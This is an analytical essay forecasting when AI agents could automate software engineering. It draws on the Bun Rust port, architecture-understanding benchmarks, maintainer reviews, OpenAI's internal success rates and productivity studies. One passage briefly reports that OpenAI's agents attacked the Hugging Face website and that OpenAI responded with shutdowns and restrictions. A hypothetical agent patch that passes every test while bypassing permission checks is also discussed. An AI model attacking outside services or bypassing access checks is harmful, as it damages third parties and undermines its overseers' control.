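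According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics also noticed that the developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version passed. Sumner writes that they skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. Some changes may have been legitimate. For example, one test required Bun to give an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version failed the test because it could read the file.

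Passing the tests took 11 days, but the first stable release came 14 weeks after the merge, on 20 August. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists a series of missed release dates. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. These counts suggest that agents were producing changes faster than the project could review them. They don't show that the port was faulty, because the team was also adding features and letting agents propose many unrelated fixes. *Bun v1.4.1*, released on 4 September, fixed another 202 issues, an unknown number of them from the port (jarred, 2026).

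The new version works in practice. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. At the cloud company Prisma, database connections in the old version stopped working after a paused machine resumed, and one of the company's engineers told Bun's developers that the Rust version handled this perfectly. Rust's contribution to later improvements is less clear. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, but attributes this to changes in how Bun manages memory and timers, which the team could perhaps have made in Zig too.

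### Size and difficulty

Three engineers working for a year would spend about 6,000 hours, or roughly four hours for each of Bun's 1,448 files. A four-hour task was within the 50% time horizon of the best models of early 2026. Some files were harder than the average suggests, and making the files work together took additional effort. But agents could do a job hundreds of times longer than their measured horizons partly because most of the port consisted of many moderate tasks, with automatic checks to catch failures.

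Liu (2026) stresses that the Rust version of Bun inherited an architecture and data structures that people had developed in Zig, so the agents did not have to design the program. The port therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can choose a good structure for a large program. Assessing that ability requires tests of design knowledge.

Redwood Research had argued in March that agents were already far better at this kind of work than their scores on METR's tasks suggested. Its argument covers software tasks that are cheap and easy to verify and need few new ideas. On these, the author estimated that public models with a good harness had a 50% time horizon between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had previously expected it to be four times as long. The horizon at 90% success was much shorter.

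When checks are quick and easy to run, AI companies can use them in training, and an agent can use them during the task to repair its own mistakes. The agent can then keep making progress through months of work even if it isn't very reliable at any single step. This works less well for programs that are hard to build in small steps, such as those that run across many computers at once.

The author tested the idea on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. With one to two hours of written guidance and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to a large commercial product in some respects, though it lacked features and had bugs. On a much smaller AI research problem, which involved improving something that experts had already optimised, the agents made between a few days' and slightly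 over a week's progress. This project was harder for them, despite its size, because it depended on judgement, and they were poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

Nobody else can check the author's estimates of how long people would have taken, because he didn't name the projects. He had also built the harness himself. Code quality was low, and he had to remind the agents to keep working and tidy up. The Bun port two months later is a better-documented example of the same pattern, but it was easier because there was a working program to copy and a test suite that people had built up over years. An agent that has to write its own tests can put the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code. Redwood Research suggests having several models write tests and improving the tests along the way, which reduces this risk but can't remove a misunderstanding that all the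 models share.

Size therefore deserves less weight in a forecast than it received in 2025, when *AI 2027*'s coding forecast allowed several months of progress for the step to large codebases. The Bun port far exceeded that milestone, at least in line count. Allowing extra time for size still makes sense for changes that are hard to divide or that existing tests don't cover, which are common in ordinary company work. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. Combined with the factor of 20, this implies that horizons on easily checked work are 40 to 60 times as long as on those randomly chosen tasks.

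## Testing whether agents understand a system's architecture

An agent that ports a program, as in the Bun project, can keep the design people already chose, but one that adds features has to understand the design well enough not to damage it. Researchers can test three parts of this understanding separately: recovering dependencies, inferring the design's rules, and predicting the consequences of changes in order to choose between them. An agent can be good at one and poor at another. For example, it might list every dependency without noticing that a certain kind of dependency never occurs, or that its absence is deliberate.

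### A patch that passes every test

Suppose a company's billing program has 40 web pages, a layer of service functions and a database. The pages get their data from the service functions, which are the only code that queries the database. The service functions also check which records each employee may see. An engineer asks an agent to show the number of unpaid invoices on each customer's page, and the agent writes a database query in the page's own code. A new test creates a customer with three unpaid invoices, opens the page as an administrator and finds the number 3. All the older tests pass too.

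The patch still has a fault, because an employee with limited access now sees a count that includes invoices hidden from them. It will also cause a problem later if the company decides that disputed invoices no longer count as unpaid, because an engineer will change the service function and this one page will keep using the old definition.

To avoid the shortcut, the agent has to trace how the other pages get their data, notice that none of them queries the database directly, and judge whether this is a rule or a coincidence. It then has to work out what a direct query would bypass.

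A test can enforce the rule, but only after someone has recognised it. A short program could read the import lines at the top of each page's code, which list the other files the page uses, and fail if any line names the database module. The agent would see the failure and move its query. But this test would miss a page that reached the database through a helper function.

### Theory of Code Space

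In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) tested how well agents recover dependencies and infer rules. His software generates small Python programs of 27 to 30 files that process data in a series of stages. The files have uninformative names such as mod_a.py, and some are leftovers that play no part in the main process. The agent has 20 actions, too few to open every file. It can use each one to open a file, run a search that returns only locations, or read the short description of one function.

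After every three actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down what it believes about the program: the parts, their dependencies, the rules, its confidence in each dependency, and the areas it hasn't explored. These reports don't use up any actions. They show how the agent's stated beliefs change, including whether it forgets things it had right.

The three programs in the experiment have 224 dependencies. About two thirds are import statements. Most of the others are calls that one file makes to another while the program runs. The rest come from a configuration file that lists which stages to load, or from one file's output becoming another's input. A tool that only follows imports would miss the third that aren't import statements. Sapunov also planted 15 or 16 rules in each program, such as a ban on one stage importing another except through a shared interface. There is evidence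 of each rule in a test, in the documentation or in the structure of the code.

The score for dependencies combines precision, the share of the agent's stated dependencies that are correct, with recall, the share of the real ones that it stated:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 98% and a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.66. Almost everything it stated was correct, but it left out half of the dependencies. The table also includes two simple programs that opened files and listed their imports without using a language model.

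| Model or method | Dependency F1 | Precision | Recall | Rule F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.68 | 78% | 60% | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 98% | 50% | 0.78 |
| Simple program, configuration files first | 0.58 | 74% | 48% | 0 |
| Simple program, files in random order | 0.54 | 100% | 37% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 64% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 76% | 21% | 0.42 |
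| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 100% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 90% | 8% | 0.13 |

Four of the six models mapped dependencies less well than a program that opened files at random, partly because they lost track of what they had read. Gemini 2.5 Pro had built a reasonable map after nine actions and then dropped 12 correct dependencies in a single report. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five files it had looked at most recently. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost a correct dependency, so larger models don't necessarily avoid this problem. The models may have known more than they reported, but such omissions would still hurt an agent that relies on its own notes during a long task.

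The best model found only 18% of the calls that files make to each other at run time, which are among the links an engineer follows to see what a change will affect. The low score is partly due to strict grading, which counted a dependency only if both file names and the type matched exactly. An agent that correctly identified a call but added the function's name got no credit. Of the 40 wrong dependencies that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported, only two were made up entirely, and 45% confused one type with another.

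The scores for rules are even more sensitive to how the instructions are worded. Every model scored zero with an earlier set of instructions. Clearer definitions and worked examples raised the three best scores to between 0.52 and 0.78, but only under a looser standard for what counted as a match. A forecaster who had seen only the zeros would have concluded that agents couldn't infer design rules.

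Sapunov also gave two models all the files at once. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse this way than when it explored for itself (0.46 against 0.68), while Gemini 2.5 Flash did better (0.70 against 0.47). Both improved when the software chose the best-connected files for them, which suggests that they explore inefficiently. Keeping its earlier reports in the context raised GPT-5.3-Codex's dependency score from 0.54 to 0.68. Doing the same for Gemini barely changed its dependency score but nearly doubled its score for rules. A harness that helps one model map a codebase may therefore do little for another.

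Sapunov calls the results preliminary. He ran each model once on each program, with one prompt and one kind of architecture. The newest models he tested date from early 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. His software can change a program partway through a test to see whether the agent revises its map, but he left that experiment for later. He also has yet to test whether a good map leads to better engineering. We can therefore learn little from his results about how well agents predict the consequences of a change.

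### RepoProbe

Generated programs lack the history and odd decisions of real ones. In *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used questions that developers had asked about real projects. They argue that benchmarks built from bug reports let a model skip much of the work of understanding a repository, because the reports often include an error log that names the faulty file. In GitHub's Discussions section, developers tend to ask how or why something works, without saying where to look.

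The researchers, from Tencent and Zhejiang University, collected 5,233 answered discussions from popular projects that began in 2024 or later. They removed those that relied on images, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to select 2,613 that required understanding the code. Some were about architecture, and others were about how a feature behaves or how a particular piece of code works. When a question or answer linked to another page, the model added a summary of that page, so an agent needed only the question and the repository.

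Evaluators often have a language model give each answer a single overall score. These scores can vary between runs and tend to favour long, fluent answers. Yang and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the answer the developers had accepted into a checklist of facts worth ten points in total. If a user asks how to store uploaded files with a different provider, the checklist might give five points for naming the right setting, three for explaining which part of the program reads it, and two for saying that no code needs to change. A well-written answer that proposes a new upload module would earn at most three.

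That answer would be an example of what Yang and colleagues call edit bias, the tendency to propose changes to code before understanding it. They found it in a substantial fraction of the failures. The leading models they tested often gave clear answers that were not technically correct or supported by the code. In the billing example, an agent with edit bias would start writing the query before looking at how the other pages get their numbers.

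Checklist grading was more reliable than overall scores in the paper's experiments, but an agent can lose points for an equally good answer that differs from the accepted reply used to write the checklist. The discussions are also public, and limiting the projects to those started since 2024 gives little protection against contamination in models trained on more recent data. The paper appeared at a conference in October 2026, but its questions were prepared with a 2025 model, so the experiments probably don't include the models released in autumn 2026.

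### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

A project's maintainers judge much of this informally when they decide whether to merge a change. METR compared this kind of judgement with automatic tests in August 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests and documentation, poor formatting and low code quality, which researchers at OpenAI also complain about.

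METR published a larger comparison in March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this human baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

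Maintainers rejected some of those patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, which the tests had missed, rather than for their architecture. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally receive comments and try again. If maintainers accepted half of the patches at first and half of the remainder after each round of comments, they would accept 88% after two rounds. They would also write 75 sets of comments for every 100 patches, which would still take a good deal of their time.

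Neither comparison includes a model released in 2026. METR found suggestive evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the data cover too few models and reviewers to support a trend line. For forecasters, the baseline may be the more lasting result. A benchmark of design judgement needs a baseline because even good engineers don't agree with any particular reviewer 100% of the time.

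### Extending the same code over many rounds

Maintainers have to guess whether a patch will cause trouble later. Making the agent keep working on its own code is another way to find out. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark that Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues released in 2026, has 20 problems divided into 93 stages. At each stage, the agent has to extend its earlier program to meet new requirements. The requirements describe what the program should do and leave its internal structure to the agent, so a poor early design makes later stages harder.

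None of the 11 models tested completed a whole problem, and the best one passed 17.2% of the stages. With a stage pass rate that low, we should expect almost no completed problems. Problems average 4.65 stages, so if the results of each stage were independent, a model that passed 17.2% of stages would complete a whole problem less than once in 3,000 attempts. Under the same assumption, a model that passed 90% of stages would complete about 61% of problems, so the completion rate could rise quickly as models improve.

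The measurements of code quality are more informative about architecture. In about 80% of runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions, and in about 90%, the share of redundant code grew. When agents were instructed to write cleaner code, their code started out better, but its quality still declined.

SWE-CI, also from 2026, uses the histories of real projects. Its 100 tasks cover an average of 233 days and 71 recorded changes each, and the agent moves an old version of the program towards a newer one in repeated rounds. Later rounds count for more, because that is when earlier shortcuts cause problems. Most of the models tested broke at least one working feature in more than three-quarters of the tasks.

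These benchmarks come closest to testing whether an agent can foresee the consequences of its choices. But they cover only changes that the benchmarks' developers selected in advance, over much shorter periods than the life of a commercial product. Both sets of results also come from models that the leading agents of late 2026 outperform on other coding tests.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, provides more recent evidence on judgement. It included some tasks without an automatic score, though these concern AI research rather than software architecture. In one, a model designs a new test of AI ability, and METR's researchers score the design. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments, and it did this worse than people did.

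According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The summary also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if a design can be competent enough to clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would use. METR's wording suggests that models have improved at this work, but not that they can replace the people who do it.

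Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. There is also no established way to convert a rating for designing AI tests into a prediction about designing software. Both tasks require foreseeing how a plan might fail, but a software architect can look at an existing program and its past faults.

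### Does training on checkable work leave judgement behind?

One explanation for these results is that AI companies train models mainly on work a computer can grade. A test suite can score an attempt in minutes, but a bad design may not cause trouble for a year. Experts could review the designs instead, but reviewing 100,000 attempts at an hour each would take about 50 working years. If this explanation is right, coding ability should keep growing quickly and design judgement should fall behind.

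The weaker results on METR's judgement tasks fit this account. OpenAI's figures fit it less well, because its agents succeeded far less often at writing code for serving models than at monitoring training runs. Engineers can check this code fairly easily by measuring its speed and comparing its output with the old version's. If ease of checking were the main cause, agents should have done better at writing it. The difficulty may come instead from how much of a large system the agent has to understand before changing anything.

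Naam points out that benchmarks graded by computer favour clear-cut tasks. Infobae reports that METR made a similar reservation about its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, because the index behind the estimate measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Coding trends are therefore a poor guide to progress in architecture, which could be fast or slow if nobody is measuring it.

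Judgement has improved. METR's ratings rose within a year, and the two strongest models in Sapunov's experiment recovered most of the planted rules under the looser standard. But improvement in one area doesn't guarantee improvement in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer and generally stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored lower on both dependencies and rules. One run per program isn't enough to be sure of that order, however.

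A forecast depends on whether judgement trails coding by a fixed amount of time or improves more slowly. Suppose coding needs six more doublings to reach some level and each takes four months, so it gets there in two years. If judgement is always a year behind, it gets there in three. If judgement takes eight months to double, it needs four years even from the same starting point, and the gap is larger for more distant targets. The published results are compatible with either pattern.

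People who doubt that judgement will delay automation also point out that human architects disagree with each other. The disagreement can be large, as the maintainers showed when they rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. If two experienced engineers would choose the same design only 70% of the time, an agent that agrees with either of them 65% of the time is close to human level. This argument is strongest for close decisions, such as whether to split a module in two. Few engineers would defend a page that skips the permission check, so differences of taste don't excuse an agent that makes such mistakes.

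The strongest reason to expect a smaller delay is that good tests can replace some judgement. In *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a benchmark from Epoch AI, agents rebuild entire programs without access to the original source code. They can't copy the original's internal structure, so they have to find one that works. A company that only needs the program to behave correctly may not care whether it is well designed, especially if agents can later rewrite it cheaply. That reasoning is weaker for a program that must keep changing while customers depend on it.

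Developers can also have computers grade part of a design's quality. They could use checklists like those of Yang and colleagues to reward agents for explaining a codebase correctly. To compare two designs, a company could have agents add the same ten features to each, five times, and count the failures and the cost. Those 100 runs might take a day, while the same comparison through ordinary maintenance might take a year, and the results could serve as training data. Someone would still have to choose the ten features, and a design that handles them well may do badly on what customers actually request.

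## Comparing benchmark trends with work inside companies

Researchers choose benchmark tasks partly because they can score them. AI companies can also measure how often agents finish the tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind, which show agents improving quickly but still failing often, even on tasks far shorter than the best models' time horizons.

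### How OpenAI counts a success

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of unaided success rates on research tasks. The estimates for October were 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March.

These tasks come from what people in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers, ask coding agents to do, so the set is not fixed. In September, OpenAI explained how it had scored an earlier batch. It used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

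Leaving out uncertain cases can shift the success rate in either direction. If agents succeed on 40 tasks, fail on 40 and have unclear results on 20, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An AI classifier may also accept work that only looks finished.

The September rates included successes where a researcher had stepped in to help, while the November rates cover only unaided work. Naam notes that OpenAI also updated its methodology between the two reports, so their figures don't belong on one trend line. Including aided work can raise the rates substantially. If over half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved help in October, as in the September data, agents working with some help finished over 70% of these tasks, twice as many as they finished alone. The proportion needing help had probably fallen by then, so 70% may be too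 high.

### Which work the agents finish

The table shows unaided success by kind of work, using figures from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar. Rows may overlap because some are broad categories and others are single kinds of task.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
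| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents did worse at building software than at explaining or analysing things, although coding appears to be their strongest skill on the benchmarks. Software may be held to a stricter standard, since a small mistake can stop a server from starting but still leave a summary useful. The estimated human time can also mislead, because some long tasks, such as watching a training run for four hours, require more patience than skill.

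Some OpenAI researchers also told the company that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely before using it at a larger scale, according to Infobae. TechRadar also reports weaknesses in experiment planning and unreliable results. If the classifier counted some of this work as successful, 46% overstates how much a careful engineer would accept. METR (2025) found a similar overstatement when reviewers read code that had passed tests.

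OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This is a serious caveat because such a change could plausibly explain several points of the increase in the success rate. Between January and August, use of agents grew noticeably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. If monitoring grew from 10% of tasks in March to 30% in October, and agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of other tasks in both months, the overall rate would rise from 35% to 45% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI hasn't said that the shift was this large, and it would have to occur within each range of task lengths to affect the published rates.

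### Naam's 16 minutes and 9 minutes

Naam uses these data to argue that the well-known forecasts are wrong about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates that convert Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR time horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours. He writes that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

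OpenAI's two published success rates for October allow a rough check of Naam's figure. I used the geometric midpoint of each range as the typical task length, which gives 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. A logistic curve through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because he raised OpenAI's success rates before calculating his, but it suggests that he has the scale about right.

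The benchmark side of his comparison is less certain. METR's own 80% estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI rather than 33 times. The higher multiple comes from using the index to estimate horizons for newer models. Those models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so the right multiple may lie between 15 and 33.

Another part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, and that researcher is ten times as fast (Naam's upper estimate) as the newcomers METR timed, a 16-minute task would take a newcomer 160 minutes. The gap would then shrink from 33 times to about three. Naam correctly replies that the gaps are larger than tenfold, but he also has to account for other differences.

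One of these is that researchers sometimes give agents unclear or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes break. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for both problems and says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. However, the size of the adjustment matters a great deal at 80% success. If, for example, 15% of tasks of every length can't succeed for such reasons, the agent has to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. With the slope of METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizons would shrink as follows.

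| Tasks that can't succeed | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 15% | 1.9 | 11 |

At 20%, no task is short enough for an 80% success rate. A company's 80% horizon may therefore reflect how clearly its staff write requests as much as how capable its agents are. The 50% horizon is a better basis for comparing real work with benchmarks, but the gap is still large. The rough curve gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours at OpenAI, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks.

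These explanations show that METR's figures and Naam's can both be accurate, because they measure different things. The gap still matters to a forecast, though. A company's engineers do know their own code, and their requests are often vague, so a forecast of when agents can replace those engineers should use a horizon that includes both disadvantages.

### Is the gap growing?

A gap that stays the same size only delays automation. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a delay of about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues similarly argued that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of 10, in under a decade agents would be able to do a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks.

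More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, subtracting a fixed number of doublings from the benchmark trend would still give dates that are too early.

Repeating the rough curve for March, with OpenAI's rates of 23% and 13%, gives some support for this.

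| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% success | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

On these figures, agents became much better at tasks they often fail but hardly more reliable on short ones. However, the second row is very sensitive to small errors. If the March rate on the longer tasks had been 16% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would have been only three minutes, and it would then have doubled about every three months. Naam's estimate should be less sensitive to such errors because OpenAI's charts cover more task lengths. At 50% success, the horizon took somewhat longer to double than the four months that benchmarks suggest, but the difference is too small to rule out the same trend.

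The period from June to October was also unusual. On 20 July, after its agents attacked the website Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down the system that ran its training environments and restored it with significant new restrictions. From 7 August, it required Astra to run in more secure research environments. Teams had to change how they worked, and some agents may have failed because they lacked access they needed. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of this effect. Researchers were also handing over more high-level work, which could hold the success rate down even as the agents improved. Four months is only one doubling at the expected rate, so a few more months of data would provide much better evidence.

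Google's nine-minute figure isn't enough to tell whether the gap is growing, because Naam takes it from a chart that covers a single period. Google DeepMind published the chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam describes an adjustment for unclear tasks and tool errors only for OpenAI, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Google released a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of both, Zvi complained that he often had no way to tell what the safety report's scores meant.

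Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. These findings fit Naam's view of the present, but they could hold even if agents' horizons were much longer than nine minutes, because other parts of research can limit its speed. They may not hold at other companies, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

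### Why activity grows faster than automation

Companies more often publish the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and Google has put the share at 75% for its new code. Both shares could be this high even if people were writing as much code as before. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an agent adds 400, AI writes 80% of the code without taking over any of the engineer's original work. The 400 lines might be an experiment that nobody would have bothered to write before.

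GitHub's data show this kind of growth on a large scale. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual *Octoverse 2026* report, reports that pull requests that started as an agent's draft rose from 17% of all pull requests in March to over 40% in September. There were 110 million of these in September, about six times as many as in March. These numbers imply that total pull requests rose from about 108 million a month to as many as 275 million, and that those without a detected agent draft rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Even if the agents' share in September was 45%, the others grew by about half. GitHub may have failed to detect some agents' drafts, but agents seem to have mostly added to what people were doing.

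A person may also rewrite an agent's draft before merging the pull request. In September, developers merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. In February, the rate for agent-started pull requests was 83%, lower than for the others. But about 55% of all commits (recorded changes) since June have come from new repositories. In a new personal project, the person who starts the agent may also be the only reviewer, so a merge there is weaker evidence of quality than one in a program with paying customers.

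The AI share of pull requests in GitHub's report varies widely with what GitHub counts. Among merged pull requests, it detected AI involvement in about 40% to 44% of those in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but only 21% to 34% in Java, C# and C++. GitHub also sorted a sample of public repositories created between 2022 and 2026 by industry. The share of pull requests by agents was highest in construction, at about 9%.

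The growth looks even larger when measured in smaller units. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that commits grew sixfold in a year and merged pull requests fourfold. That is about 50% more commits per merged pull request, which may only mean that agents save their work more often.

OpenAI's figures on its own use of agents have the same limitation. The average researcher's daily use of agents there rose from the equivalent of half a working day to 5.7 working days. By mid-October, over two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth ran at least 16. OpenAI's models did not improve anywhere near eleven times as fast over roughly the same period. Its internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch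 AI measured for the industry from late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, and the agents' recent work may take months to affect a finished model. Still, a forecaster who used agent hours to measure progress would greatly overestimate it.

### What happened when researchers timed developers

METR (2025) ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saves time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools from early 2025. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

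The result is old by the standards of the field, but it remains a good reason not to rely on users' estimates of their own productivity. A simple calculation shows how an agent that often succeeds can still slow people down. Suppose a person takes T hours to do a task by hand, and c hours to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand after all. With a success rate of p, the expected time is

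c + (1 − p) × T.

This is less than T only if p is greater than c/T. If instructions and checking take one hour on a three-hour task, the agent saves time only if it succeeds in more than a third of attempts. Using it would increase the expected time to 3.3 hours at OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, but reduce it to 2.6 hours at the October rate of 46%. If instructions and checking took only 15 minutes, the agent would have saved time in both months. The calculation assumes that people notice every failure and learn nothing useful from it. Even so, it shows why complaints about slop matter, since extra checking time can cancel out the gain from a higher success rate.

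METR repeated the trial with newer tools and found signs of a material speed-up, but its *Progress Report* (2026) called the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI would halve the time on five, saving 25% overall. If the developer withholds three of those five, the remaining seven tasks take six hours with AI instead of seven, so the measured saving is only 14%.

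Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If a developer starts four agents together and finishes all four tasks two hours later, each task has taken two hours by the clock. If each would have taken 90 minutes by hand, AI appears to have slowed every task down, even though it cut the total time from six hours to two. METR is now looking at alternatives such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts. These can cover far more work, but they again require estimating how long a person would have taken.

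Studies can also measure finished software rather than individual developers' work. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled. Some of the extra work may have improved quality or gone into unfinished projects, but much of it evidently didn't reach users as new software.

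### When coding is only part of the job

One reason for the gap between activity and output is that engineers also plan, review, test and wait for other people. If coding takes up a share s of the job and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

The first term in the brackets is the time for everything other than coding, and the second is the coding time after the speedup. If coding is 40% of the job and becomes five times as fast, the job takes 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 of the original time, which makes it 1.47 times as fast.

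| Coding's share of the job | Coding 2× as fast | Coding 5× as fast | Coding 10× as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The gains shrink as coding gets faster. In the 40% example, coding takes up 12% of the job after the fivefold speed-up, so doubling coding speed from there makes the whole job only 6% faster. Even instant coding wouldn't double the speed of a team that spends 60% of its time on other work. In September, OpenAI made the same point about research when it wrote that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of people's effort and become the important bottlenecks.

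Agents can also make the rest of the job slower. Suppose review was 20% of the original job and now takes 50% longer because there is more code to read. The total time in the example rises from 0.68 to 0.78 of the original, and the overall speed-up falls to 1.28 times.

The formula underestimates the overall speed-up if agents also speed up other work, as they seem to at OpenAI. Several teams there have held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance has declined in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents also succeeded more often at communication and analysis than at building infrastructure. If the other 60% of the job became only 1.5 times as fast, the overall speed-up in the example would rise from 1.47 to 2.08, a bigger gain than from making coding instant.

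It also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes much less time to write, a team might try ten versions of a feature and keep the best, instead of arguing about which one to build. Output could then improve by more than the time saved suggests. AI researchers have less freedom to do this, because every extra experiment needs computing power. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the increase can't all be attributed to its agents.

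## Turning a trend into a date for automated engineering

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to decide how capable agents must be to do the job. That requirement is much harder to estimate than agents' current time horizon, and how much it affects the date depends on whether doubling times change along the way.

### A simple forecast

Suppose the best agent had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours at the start of April 2026, a little below Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose also that agents could replace a coding staff once they completed 80% of the tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is

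log2(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3.

If each doubling takes four months, the required doublings take 37 months and end in May 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 25 months and end in May 2028. The table shows the same calculation for other requirements.

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 h) | October 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 |
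| Working year (2,000 h) | May 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 h) | July 2028 | November 2029 | May 2032 |
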